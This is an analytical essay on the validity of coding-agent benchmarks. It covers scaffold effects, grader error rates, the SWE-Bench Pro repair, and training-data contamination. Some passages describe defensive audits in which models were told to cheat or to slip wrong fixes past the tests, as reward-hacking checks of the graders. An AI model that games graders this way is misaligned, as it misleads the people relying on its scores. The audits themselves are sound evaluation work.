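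Cost and speed are easier to find. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a leaderboard that ranks systems by their average score over five attempts, each lasting up to 20 hours, and lists average cost and time separately. Epoch AI also records the cost and number of steps for each system on DeepSWE, and Artificial Analysis plots scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0 against cost. Buyers can decide how much extra cost or time a higher score is worth, which is probably better than leaving that decision to a benchmark builder.

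### A score for a model and its scaffold

Jarmak (2026) writes in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that coding agents are "evaluated as models but deployed as systems". Scores can differ between scaffolds by more than the 4 points that CAIS found for GPT-5.4. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-Bench Pro in a standard scaffold, or harness, and 55.4% in Claude Code.

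*Position: Coding Benchmarks Are Misaligned with Agentic Software Engineering* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) argues that coding benchmark scores measure the wrong thing. According to the paper, a working coding agent depends on project documents, automated checks and reviewers as well as its model, and often on an outer program that divides the work among several agents. A benchmark reduces all this to one number, so developers cannot tell from a low score which part to fix. The paper also objects to tests derived from a single human solution, which may penalize a different but equally good design.

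They anticipate the objection that benchmarks should score the whole system because that is what users experience. They agree that such scores are useful but also want the parts measured separately, just as programmers test both individual functions and the finished program. All six authors work at Tessl, which has built its own agent system, so they have an interest in the view that the model is only a small part of the product.

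Their main evidence is the Terminal-Bench leaderboard, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% in Claude Code and 79.8% in another scaffold, ForgeCode. They conclude from such differences that a model's score in one scaffold is "uninformative" about whether it would solve a given task in another.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides a more controlled test on a repaired set of 642 tasks. It tests three models in each of three scaffolds, with one counted attempt per task. Mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and have no such limit.

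| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 points |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 points |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 points |

Dan and colleagues then divided the variance in the pass-or-fail results by source. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65%, the scaffold for 0.29%, and particular pairings of model and scaffold for 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation in how individual runs did on individual tasks, which includes luck.

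It would be a mistake to conclude that models hardly matter. If two systems attempt the same tasks and pass shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of them, with an average of *p*, the choice of system explains this share of the variance in single results:

$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2}{4\,p\,(1-p)}$$

For pass rates of 90% and 80%, this share is only about 2%, although most buyers would consider a 10-point gap large. Comparing the model's share with the scaffold's is more useful. Of the 3.3% that depends on the system, the model accounts for about 80%, the scaffold for 9% and the pairing of the two for 11%.

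*Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) reached a similar result for SWE-bench Verified with a different method, which estimates each system's ability from the tasks it solved. Among 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the model accounted for 81% of the variance in ability, the scaffold for 14% and the pairing for 5%. Because the sample is small, the scaffold's true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 39%. Across all 166 public runs, the scaffold's share appears to be 38%, but 93 of the 111 models ran in only one scaffold, so the data cannot reliably separate the model's effect from the scaffold's. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the paper attributes 88% of the variance to the model and 8% to the scaffold.

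### Why Inkling's score moved by 7.5 points

A scaffold that makes little difference on average can make a large difference to one model. Inkling solved 66 tasks in OpenCode that it failed in Pi, and 18 in Pi that it failed in OpenCode. The net difference is 48 of the 642 tasks, or 7.5 percentage points, and a split this uneven would very rarely occur by chance. By the formula above, the choice of scaffold still explains only 1.3% of the variance in Inkling's individual results. Averaged over three models, including two whose scores barely changed, that share falls to 0.29%.

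Inkling's score also had more room to improve. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solve about 96% or more of the tasks in every scaffold, so no scaffold could add more than about 4 points to their scores. On the 51 hardest tasks, which leave more room for improvement, Kimi K3 solved 41 in Pi and 45 in OpenCode, while Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode.

Dan and colleagues do not trace Inkling's failures to a particular feature of Pi. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, suggest a cause for a similar case. The model Qwen3.8-27B solved 8 to 9 points fewer tasks in OpenCode than in two other scaffolds. Some of its replies were cut off at a length limit, and OpenCode did not let it continue them. A model that writes shorter replies would not have this problem. Gorinova and colleagues add that developers may train a model with one set of tools in mind, so that it works less well with others.

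Liu and Han ran seven models in three scaffolds and, unlike most earlier researchers, repeated runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of 13% of tasks in the median comparison, the same share as rerunning an unchanged system. No scaffold was best for every model. OpenCode trailed with Qwen3.8-27B but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

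Gorinova and colleagues are right that a score belongs to a model and scaffold together, and the 22-point range on Terminal-Bench may be real. But the entries came from different companies, which could tune their scaffolds and settings in ways that a controlled comparison rules out. "Uninformative" is also too strong. Bulut held back 36 combinations of model and scaffold and predicted each score from the model's average in its other runs. The predictions were off by 7.2 points on average, which is accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two leading models a few points apart.

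The scaffold often has a larger effect on cost. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. In Liu and Han's runs, the most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest for some models, but three to four times as much for another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) notes that developers care about the cost of each solved task, the time it takes and how much supervision the agent needs, and that a score for the model alone measures none of these.

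### Narrow claims for narrow tests

Benchmark builders can answer much of this criticism by claiming less. If they claim only that a system can turn detailed descriptions into code that passes a project's tests, the benchmark doesn't need to cover design or code review.

Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, generally valid as a measure of performance on such problems, but ask for more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning. Their experts also recorded whether each paper's conclusions stayed within its own definition of the ability being measured, and answered yes 435 times and no 18 times. By that count, benchmark builders rarely claim more than their definitions allow, though a vague or contested definition allows a wide range of claims.

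The reply is sound on coverage, but it does not help with a convenience sample that misrepresents even the narrow kind of task, or with a lead too small to distinguish from luck. It also works only if the people who quote the score keep the claim narrow, and a name such as SWE-bench, where SWE stands for software engineering, suggests a broader claim. Even a narrow claim has to specify the scaffold, since Inkling solves 92% of these tasks in OpenCode but 84% in Pi.

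## Graders that reject right answers or accept wrong ones

The claim that a system solved a benchmark's tasks does not depend on the benchmark's coverage, but it still depends on the grader being accurate. A grader can fail a correct answer (a *false rejection*), which lowers the score, or pass a wrong one (a *false acceptance*), which raises it.

### From error rates to scores

Let *p* be the share of tasks that a system truly solves. Let *r* be the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that the grader fails, and *a* the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that it passes. Correct answers then contribute *p*(1 − *r*) to the score, and wrong answers contribute (1 − *p*)*a*:

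$$\text{observed pass rate} = p(1-r) + (1-p)a$$

The company Datacurve published figures of 24% for false rejections and 8.5% for false acceptances on SWE-Bench Pro. If these are *r* and *a*, the formula gives:

| True pass rate | Observed pass rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.5% |
| 60% | 49% |
| 80% | 62.5% |
| 100% | 76% |

A perfect system would score 76%, and a gap of 20 points between two systems would shrink to 13.5, because each extra point of true performance adds only 1 − *r* − *a*, or 0.675 points, to the score. As with any consistent bias, a reader who knew both rates could work back to the true figure:

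$$p = \frac{\text{observed pass rate} - a}{1 - r - a}$$

All of this assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every system. Tests that require a particular way of writing the code will reject fewer correct answers from a model that writes that way. Suppose that system A solves 70% of the tasks and the grader rejects 10% of its correct answers, while system B solves 75% and the grader rejects 24%. If the grader accepts 8.5% of wrong answers from both (*a* = 8.5%), A scores 65.6% and B scores 59.1%, so the worse system scores higher.

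### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve released its figures in May 2026 with its own benchmark, DeepSWE. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve drew 30 tasks at random from each benchmark and ran ten model configurations three times on every task, for 900 attempts per benchmark. A language model then judged whether each code change solved the problem. DeepSWE's tests did far better than SWE-Bench Pro's by this measure, with 1.1% false rejections and 0.3% false acceptances.

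Datacurve has a commercial interest in the result because it sells code datasets and private benchmarks (McKay, *Datacurve Raises $15M Series A led by Chemistry*). But it published its tasks, attempts and software, so others can check the work. A bigger weakness is that no human reviewers gave the verdicts. The 900 attempts also come from only 30 tasks, so one badly tested task could account for 30 false rejections.

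The percentages probably have the wrong denominators for the formula. VentureBeat also reports that the tests misgraded 32% of attempts overall. If they had rejected 24% of the correct answers and accepted 8.5% of the wrong ones, the overall error rate would be between 8.5% and 24%. But 24 and 8.5 add up to 32.5, which suggests that both are shares of all attempts.

In that case *r* and *a* depend on how many attempts passed. If half did, then 41.5% of all attempts were correct and passed, and 24% were correct and failed, for a total of 65.5% correct. This makes *r* 24/65.5, or 37%, and *a* 8.5/34.5, or 25%. True pass rates of 60% and 80% would appear as 48% and 56%, shrinking the 20-point gap to 8 points. The table above therefore illustrates the formula but is not suitable for correcting real SWE-Bench Pro scores.

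### Tests that are too strict

In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. The tests or the description had serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required a particular implementation, in 26 they checked for something the description did not mention, and the other 7 had different faults.

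The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because o3, a strong model, often failed them, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the full 500. The 362 tasks OpenAI did not choose may also contain flaws, but not ones that regularly made o3 fail.

One of the flawed tasks comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. Pylint includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in other programs. The issue is a request for pyreverse to read type hints, so that a parameter written as `a: str = None` appears in the diagram as a string. The reference fix adds a function named `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, but the issue never mentions that name. If a system gives its function another name, the import fails and so do the tests, even if the diagram would have been correct.

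Another comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` looks for numbers *x* whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. For *a* = 17 × 17, *n* = 5 and *p* = 17, one answer is 0, because both 0<sup>5</sup> and 289 are divisible by 17. The function missed this answer, and the task description covers only this bug. But the original pull request resolved three issues and also made the function work when *p* is not prime, as with the four square roots of 1 for *p* = 8, which are 1, 3, 5 and 7. The tests cover all three issues. OpenAI's models often fixed the bug in the description but failed the tests for the other changes.

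Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched automatically for overly strict tests. They gave two language models each task's instructions and fail-to-pass tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. They flagged a task only if both models answered no. On tasks that human auditors had already checked, this method caught 89% of those the auditors had found too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those that seemed fine. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35% of public SWE-Bench Pro tasks. One flagged task is to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the field to return the text "0-0-0", which the instructions do not mention.

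Because a flag is only a model's judgment, Aggarwal and Hu also had a model loosen the excess requirements and retested 2,186 failed code changes from the 30 highest-scoring submissions to Verified. Of these, 61% passed, but looser tests also accept more wrong answers. When the model had to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed changes passed, and most of the passing changes they inspected were incomplete fixes. The 61% is therefore an upper limit on the share of the retested changes that were correct. If all the changes that passed were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain between 33 and 60 of the 500 tasks.

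METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, seems to have found the opposite. It showed project maintainers 31 code changes, covering 27 issues, that had failed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The tests had rejected a valid fix for only one of those issues.

The two results can be reconciled because METR judged particular code changes, while OpenAI judged tasks. A system can submit a bad fix to a task whose tests would also have rejected a good one. OpenAI also deliberately chose tasks where false rejections were likely, while METR's patches came from a pilot and a later check.

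METR's maintainers also judged whether they would merge the code, which is a higher standard than whether it works. They accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their own projects had merged in the past. A working but untidy change could therefore fail both the tests and the review, and METR would not count it as a false rejection. The sample was also only 27 issues, which METR did not choose at random. Even in a random sample of that size, one case would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 19%. METR's result is a reason to doubt that false rejections are common among all failures, but it does not cast doubt on the flaws that OpenAI's engineers found.

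### Tests that are too weak

A project's tests are meant to check the change its programmers made, not to catch every wrong change somebody else might make, so some wrong changes pass.

*UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from seaborn, a charting library. The issue asks for a curve-fitting function that handles missing data in either input, *x* or *y*. The original test uses data with values missing from both inputs at once. One AI-written fix passes this test but crashes when only *x* has missing values. The team had GPT-4o write extra tests, and two team members reviewed every case where an AI-written fix and the reference fix behaved differently. They found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 Verified tasks.

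They also found that the software that reads the test results sometimes misread them, for instance when a result ran over two lines. After correcting both problems, they counted 345 wrong fixes that had passed on Verified and on a smaller set called SWE-bench Lite. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the Verified leaderboard.

The benchmark's software can also miss errors that the project's own tests would catch. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) reports that *SWE-bench* grading ignores test files that the original pull request did not modify, and that this makes systems look considerably better than they are. The paper also introduces PatchDiff, a program that writes tests on which an AI-written fix and the reference fix give different results. Such a difference identifies behavior to check, but the AI's fix may still be a valid alternative.

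The largest estimate for Verified comes from Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*. They had models write plausible but wrong fixes and then write tests to catch them. The top 30 systems had produced 11,041 fixes that passed the original tests, and the new tests rejected 2,184 of them (19.78%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

This 19.78% is the share of accepted answers that were wrong, whereas *a* in the formula is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts. The 30 systems made 15,000 attempts in total. If the original tests rejected no correct work and the new tests are right, 8,857 attempts were correct and 6,143 were wrong. The original tests accepted 2,184 of the wrong ones, so *a* is about 36%.

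Reviewers could disagree about whether the new tests catch missed bugs or are too strict. In one task, Django has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five AI-written fixes do not, and the new tests reject them because they would fail if someone had set the password as a number. The issue asks for a change in how Django passes the password and, at least in the paper's summary, does not mention numbers.

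Estimates of how many passing DeepSWE attempts are wrong depend heavily on who judges them and by what standard. *TestJack* (2026) describes a system that writes new tests for requirements that a passing answer may violate. It found that 43.5% of passing DeepSWE attempts were wrong, as quoted in Rajan (2026), *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*. Rajan's own check covered 1,344 passing fixes from five leading models. Of these, 542 behaved differently from the reference fix on something the instructions require, two models agreed that 47 were wrong, and a stricter review by a model confirmed only 12, or 0.9%. The two audits covered different attempts and models, and Rajan treats 0.9% as a lower limit.

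Tests written by a model can be wrong. In one of Rajan's experiments, 65 of 105 such tests failed on the reference fix. Auditors can catch this error by running each test on the reference fix before using it, but that does not catch a test that copies an arbitrary choice in the fix.

False rejections and false acceptances partly cancel out in a total score. On Verified, looser tests would give the median top-30 submission at most 45 more tasks, or 9 points, while the stronger tests in *SWE-ABS* lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. A roughly correct total can still credit a system with the wrong tasks, and the two errors may not cancel equally for every system. Epoch AI labels the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* and reports using only the 484 tasks it has validated on its own equipment.

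### How systems scored 80% when 30% of the tasks were broken

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement for Verified in February 2026 and withdrew the recommendation in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains why. An automated filter scanned the instructions, tests and past attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286 that might be broken. AI agents then investigated each of these several times, running code where necessary, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each of the 286 tasks, and by their verdicts 249 were broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI summarised the two results as about 30%.

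Over the previous eight months, the best score on the same tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. If 30% of the tasks had been impossible, no system could have scored more than 70%.

Models can often still pass a broken task, and some broken tasks are too easy. OpenAI counted a task as broken if its tests were too strict or too weak, or if its instructions omitted or misstated a requirement. Weak tests raise scores. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose weak tests as the main fault, while the agents did so for only 4.1%.

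By the engineers' figures, 65.9% of the tasks were sound. A system that solved all of these and passed every task with weak tests would score 75.3%. It would need to pass only about a fifth of the remaining broken tasks to reach 80.3%.

Systems can pass tasks with overly strict tests. Aggarwal and Hu found that the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. With 23% of the tasks flagged, that gives an overall score of about 75%. A system can pass a strict test by following the conventions of the surrounding code or by guessing what the original programmer did. It may also have seen the answer before. In February, OpenAI found signs of this for Verified and, less often, for SWE-Bench Pro.

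Datacurve's figures give an impossible result when applied to the best system. If *r* were 24% and *a* were 8.5%, its score of 80.3% would mean that it had truly solved 106% of the tasks. Either the percentages have a different denominator, as the overall error rate suggests, or the best systems have fewer false rejections than the ten configurations Datacurve tested, or both.

High scores on a flawed benchmark can still mislead people comparing the top systems. In the example above, the system fails only broken tasks. A rival that solved the same sound tasks but guessed the broken tasks' unstated requirements more often would score higher without being better at repairing code from instructions.

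### The repair of SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2, a repaired version of the benchmark, in October 2026. Dan and colleagues report that 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the repair. They fixed 391 of the 731 public tasks and discarded 89, so 66% of the tasks were changed or removed and 642 remain in V2.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Grading software or test environment decides the result regardless of the solution | 228 | 19 |
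| Tests require something the instructions do not state | 119 | 22 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |

The 66% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%. For 223 tasks, the only specific change was to the files that control grading. Many of those tasks had run all of a project's tests when they needed only a few, which could exhaust the computer's memory or the time allowed. This can cause a correct answer to fail, though not necessarily every time.

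The engineers generally fixed the instructions rather than the tests. If a test checked behaviour that the instructions did not mention, they added it to the instructions without saying how the reference fix achieved it. One task asks for a scanner that lists the applications on a Mac. Some systems wrote scanners that used the folder name, "Sample.app", when they could not read an application's name. This fitted the original instructions, but the test expected "Sample", so the engineers added a requirement to remove the ".app" ending.

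A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference fix, then wrote a solution from the edited instructions. The edit went into the benchmark only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This *blind re-implementation* is good evidence against false rejection because it shows that a competent person can pass using only the instructions.

The best system on V2, Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code, solves 99.4% of the tasks, all but four. At least one leading system solves each task, so none is impossible. Fixing the old grading errors may not account for all of the rise from 80.3%, because V2 also omits 89 tasks and the systems are newer. The repairs did matter, though. Of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had gone unsolved by every system that tried the old version, and all the leading systems now solve 15.

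More precise instructions also leave less for the system to work out. That is a loss if the system could have inferred the added details from the surrounding code, but not if the original programmer chose them arbitrarily, because then nobody could have inferred them.

The blind check does not detect weak tests, since a correct solution passes those too. The engineers discarded 33 tasks, mainly for insufficient tests, and added a test check to one other task, but did not write new sets of tests. Rajan later had a model try to get wrong fixes past the tests on 100 sampled V2 tasks. It succeeded on 23, although models, not people, judged which fixes were wrong.

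### Wrong answer keys

A reasoning benchmark has the same problem if its answer key is wrong. One question might be how many whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. The right answer is 400, but an author who subtracts the 500 multiples of 2 and the 200 multiples of 5 from 1,000 removes the 100 multiples of 10 twice and gets 300. A grader using that answer would fail every system that answered correctly and pass any that made the same mistake.

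For a question with a wrong key, *r* is 100%, and *a* is the chance that a wrong answer happens to match the key. That chance is small if the answer could be any number. On a four-option multiple-choice question it is one in three for a system that picks a wrong option at random. If a share *k* of the keys are wrong, the errors have nothing to do with difficulty and wrong answers almost never match them, the observed score is roughly

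$$(1-k)\,p$$

Errors in an answer key account for a larger share of a system's recorded failures as the system becomes more accurate. If 5% of the answers in the key are wrong, a system that actually answers half the questions correctly scores 47.5%, and about 5% of its recorded failures are correct answers. A system that answers 98% correctly scores 93.1%, and 71% of its recorded failures are correct answers.

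A very high score also limits how many answers in the key can be wrong. GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the top tier of FrontierMath, so at most about 2% of the key's answers for that tier can be wrong, unless the model gave the same wrong answers. That could happen if it made the same mistakes as the question writers or had seen the key.

Broad audits count grading errors together with other faults. Rajan cites one that flagged more than a quarter of the tasks in 168 benchmarks, but Aggarwal and Hu explain that it also looked for faults in the instructions and the test environment. That figure is therefore not an estimate of how many answer keys are wrong.

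A grader with a correct reference answer can still accept wrong results if it allows too much error. Rajan tested this on Terminal-Bench-Science, whose tasks ask for scientific results such as fitted parameters and reconstructed maps. For each of 40 tasks, Rajan took the correct output, corrupted it in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted it to the grader. Five of the 40 graders accepted clearly wrong output. One accepted a map whose values were all 34% too high. Another accepted a table in which the main results were blank, because it checked only the number of rows and one minimum value. An AI agent instructed to cheat had scored zero on four of these five tasks, so looking only for cheating would have missed the faults in those four graders.

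## Answers seen in training or found during the test

Accurate grading shows that an answer is right, but not how the model got it. A model that submits the correct fix for a Django bug gets the same credit whether it worked out the fix, remembered it or copied it from a web page. *Contamination* means that test questions or answers were in the model's training data. *Runtime leakage* means that a system can find the answer in the test environment or online during the test. Both can raise a score without improving the underlying ability.

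### What a model may have seen

A model can have different degrees of exposure to a benchmark task, as the Django username task shows. It may have seen only the topic, such as an explanation that `$` in Python also matches before a final newline. It may have seen the question, in this case Grosse's issue. It may have seen the answer, because later copies of Django contain the corrected line whether or not anyone mentions the benchmark. Or it may have seen the exact text of the benchmark's record, which includes the issue, the reference fix and the tests.

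Training is meant to teach a model the topics a benchmark covers. The disputed cases are those where the training data contains something closer to a test item than its general topic, but not the exact answer. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, call a training item a *semantic duplicate* of a test item if it poses the same task in other words, so that learning to solve one is enough to solve the other. For example, one exercise in MBPP, a set of short Python problems, requires a function that flattens a nested list, and they found a differently written function that does the same job in a model's training data. Any Python course might include such a function, so training on it is ordinary study if the claim is that the model can write common functions. However, the exercise no longer tests whether the model can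 solve unfamiliar problems.

### Seeing, reciting and scoring higher

People often conflate three claims: that a model saw a test item, that it can recite the item, and that its score rose as a result.

The best evidence that a model saw a test item is finding it in the training data, but most developers keep that data secret. Recitation is easier to check, because anyone can prompt the model. A long, exact quotation that nobody could have guessed also proves that the model saw the text. A failure to recite proves little, because a model can memorize the logic of a fix and write it differently, as Wu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *BenchChecker*.

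The third claim needs a comparison with the score the model would have had without the exposure. If a model saw a share *s* of the tasks, passes a share *p*<sub>1</sub> of those, and would have passed a share *p*<sub>0</sub> of them without having seen them, contamination raised its score by

$$s\,(p_1 - p_0)$$

Suppose a model's training data includes 60% of a benchmark's tasks, and the model passes 90% of those but would have passed 85% of them anyway. Contamination then added 3 percentage points to its overall score. Researchers can't observe the 85% figure, *p*<sub>0</sub>, directly, so they estimate it from other tasks or from altered versions of the same ones.

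A model can fail a task even after seeing the answer. Wu and colleagues identified 30 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that all ten top submissions failed, even though the leading models had probably seen the fixes. In 16 of these tasks, the systems looked for the fault in the wrong part of the code.

### Searching the training data

Spiesberger and colleagues could search for test items directly because they used Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. They compared the test items with a 1% sample of the text from the first stage of training and all the text from later stages. They used a program to find the passages closest in meaning and a language model to classify which were duplicates. They found semantic duplicates for 76% of the problems they took from CodeForces, a programming-contest site, and for every MBPP exercise.

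Olmo's developers had already filtered the data to remove test items, but such filters mostly look for shared strings of words. When the team tried the filters that several AI companies have described, none removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. The team also found at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, copied word for word in the data. Olmo's developers have since corrected this.

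The judge missed about 30% of the CodeForces cases in which the training item posed a more general problem, and it wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that people had marked as different. At a 5.5% error rate, comparing a test item with 100 unrelated candidates would almost always produce at least one false match. A stronger model therefore rechecked the matches, and the 76% and 100% figures depend on that model's accuracy.

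The same team tested whether duplicates raise scores. They trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning problems in story form. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half the model had not seen. The team estimates that reworded items make up 4 in every 10,000 examples in real training data. At that rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on similar texts that were not duplicates had almost no effect. Scores on a related benchmark did not improve either, but Olmo did little better than chance on it to begin with.

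If training on some items of a benchmark also helps a model with the rest, comparing its scores on seen and unseen items will underestimate the effect of contamination. The model does solve more problems of that kind, so the gain on unseen items supports the claim that it is better at similar tasks, but not that it has a better general ability.

When a model's training data is secret, Wu and colleagues look for indirect evidence that it contained the answers. They give the model the beginnings of snippets that recur in one project but are rare elsewhere, and count how often it supplies the missing word exactly. Frequent success suggests that the model trained on the project. They then check whether the reference fix was still in the project's code shortly before the model's training cutoff. On three open models whose training data they could inspect, the method ranks a contaminated task above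 a clean one about nine times in ten.

The method flagged 326 of the 500 Verified tasks for the submission at the top of their list, which was built on the model Doubao-Seed. The submission had solved 264 of the flagged tasks (81%) and 130 of the other 174 (75%). If the two groups are equally hard, contamination added about 4 points to its score of 78.8%. On tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours, it had solved 10 of the 17 flagged tasks (59%) and 9 of the other 25 (36%), a wider gap that amounts to about four tasks.

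The flagged and clean tasks may not be equally hard. Most of the fixes are older than the models, so a task usually counts as clean because someone later removed or rewrote its fix. Code that programmers keep rewriting may be harder to repair. Wu and colleagues also found that removing the flagged tasks lowered a 2023 model's score by 42.5% in relative terms, but a 2025 model's score by only 5.2%. They conclude that newer models generalize better. A difference in difficulty could produce the same trend, because a strong model's score drops less than a weak one's when tasks get slightly harder.

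### Asking the model to recite

OpenAI built an automated probe to test how much models could recall about SWE-bench Verified tasks. GPT-5 received each task's number, description, reference fix and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out details of the task from another model, and could change its approach after each reply. The probe tested GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. A judge model rated how much new task-specific information each reply contained, and a second judge checked the strongest cases in case GPT-5 had given too much away. OpenAI staff then reviewed the examples the company published.

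All three models recited old code or details of a fix. Gemini received only the number of the Django username task and produced the corrected pattern and the location of the change. GPT-5.2 received a hint that a login function should not query the database when the username is missing. It reproduced the exact condition in the reference fix, including a check for a missing password that the hint did not mention. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and the code beneath it from the astronomy library Astropy. The Astropy fix deletes those lines, so the quotation proves only that the model had seen the old code.

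OpenAI gives examples but no recall rate for any of the models, so readers cannot tell whether the models recited five tasks or 300. It also does not report running the probe on tasks newer than the models, which would have shown how often repeated questioning leads to a lucky guess. OpenAI's probe produced fewer and milder cases on SWE-Bench Pro, where no model recited a complete fix.

The evidence that recall raised a score comes from a single case. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them require a parameter name that the instructions don't mention, so only a model that already knew the name could pass. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it.

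Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, had people question each model, revealing each issue piece by piece and recording whether the model supplied details they had not yet shown it. Every model did so for more than 65% of the Verified tasks and recalled part of the fix or the tests for more than 18%. The larger figure includes tasks for which a model named only the right file or function, which someone who knows the project might guess.

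In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) tested how well ten models could guess which file needed to change when given an issue and the project's name but no code.

| Source of the issues | Models named a correct file |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60–76% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 57–71% |
| Mostly newer issues from the same projects | 50–68% |
| Seven other popular projects | At most 53% |

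Liang and colleagues attribute the results in the first three rows to the models' memory of particular tasks, and the drop in the last row to familiarity with SWE-bench's 12 projects. The pattern remained when they left out issues that mention a file path. But OpenAI's reviewers had chosen the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions, which also make the right file easier to guess. Most of the newer issues were written after SWE-bench was, but not after the models were trained. File names are also easier to guess in some projects than in others.

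In another test, the models saw only the code just before a faulty passage and had to continue it. They reproduced at least one corrected passage exactly in 11.7% (o3-mini) to 31.6% (Claude 4 Opus) of the tasks. Some matches may be coincidence, since a passage can be a single line and Liang and colleagues give no corresponding figure for newer tasks. When models had to rewrite deleted functions, up to 34.9% of their five-token sequences matched the original on Verified, against at most 18.2% on newer issues. The comparison makes this good evidence of recall, but it does not show how many tasks the models passed because of recall, since none of these tests asked them to complete a task.

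### Old tasks, new tasks and disguises

Researchers come closer to measuring the effect of contamination when they compare a model's scores on tasks from before and after its training cutoff, the date its training data ends. The comparison works only if the tasks are equally hard. In Chen and colleagues' runs, GPT-5.4-mini solved 46.8% of SWE-bench Verified but 17.3% of 110 tasks created after its release. The newer tasks come from a different benchmark, SWE-rebench, and could be harder, so the 30-point gap is not an estimate of contamination.

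Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by disguising the old tasks. They kept the bug and the tests but reworded the issue, renamed the project's files and functions, reordered the code and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

| Model | Original tasks | Disguised tasks | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 points |
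| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 points |

The figures for Gemini cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall. In the three models that were tested with each change separately, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points, and rewording the issue lowered them by at most 2.0.

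Misleading names could make any program harder to understand. To rule this out, Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 newer tasks, and GPT-5.4-mini solved 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. This control is useful but small. The model had solved only 19 of the tasks, so a loss in the same proportion as on Verified would have been four or five tasks, and chance variation could have masked a loss that small.

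The disguise also removes a model's general familiarity with the codebase, along with any memory of the tasks. In one Django task, a model (either DeepSeek or GPT) took 37 steps with the familiar names and 217 without them, and submitted the same fix both times. A programmer who knows Django well would also slow down without the familiar names. That familiarity is a real advantage for work on Django, so the original score may be right for that use but too high for a company whose private code no model has seen.

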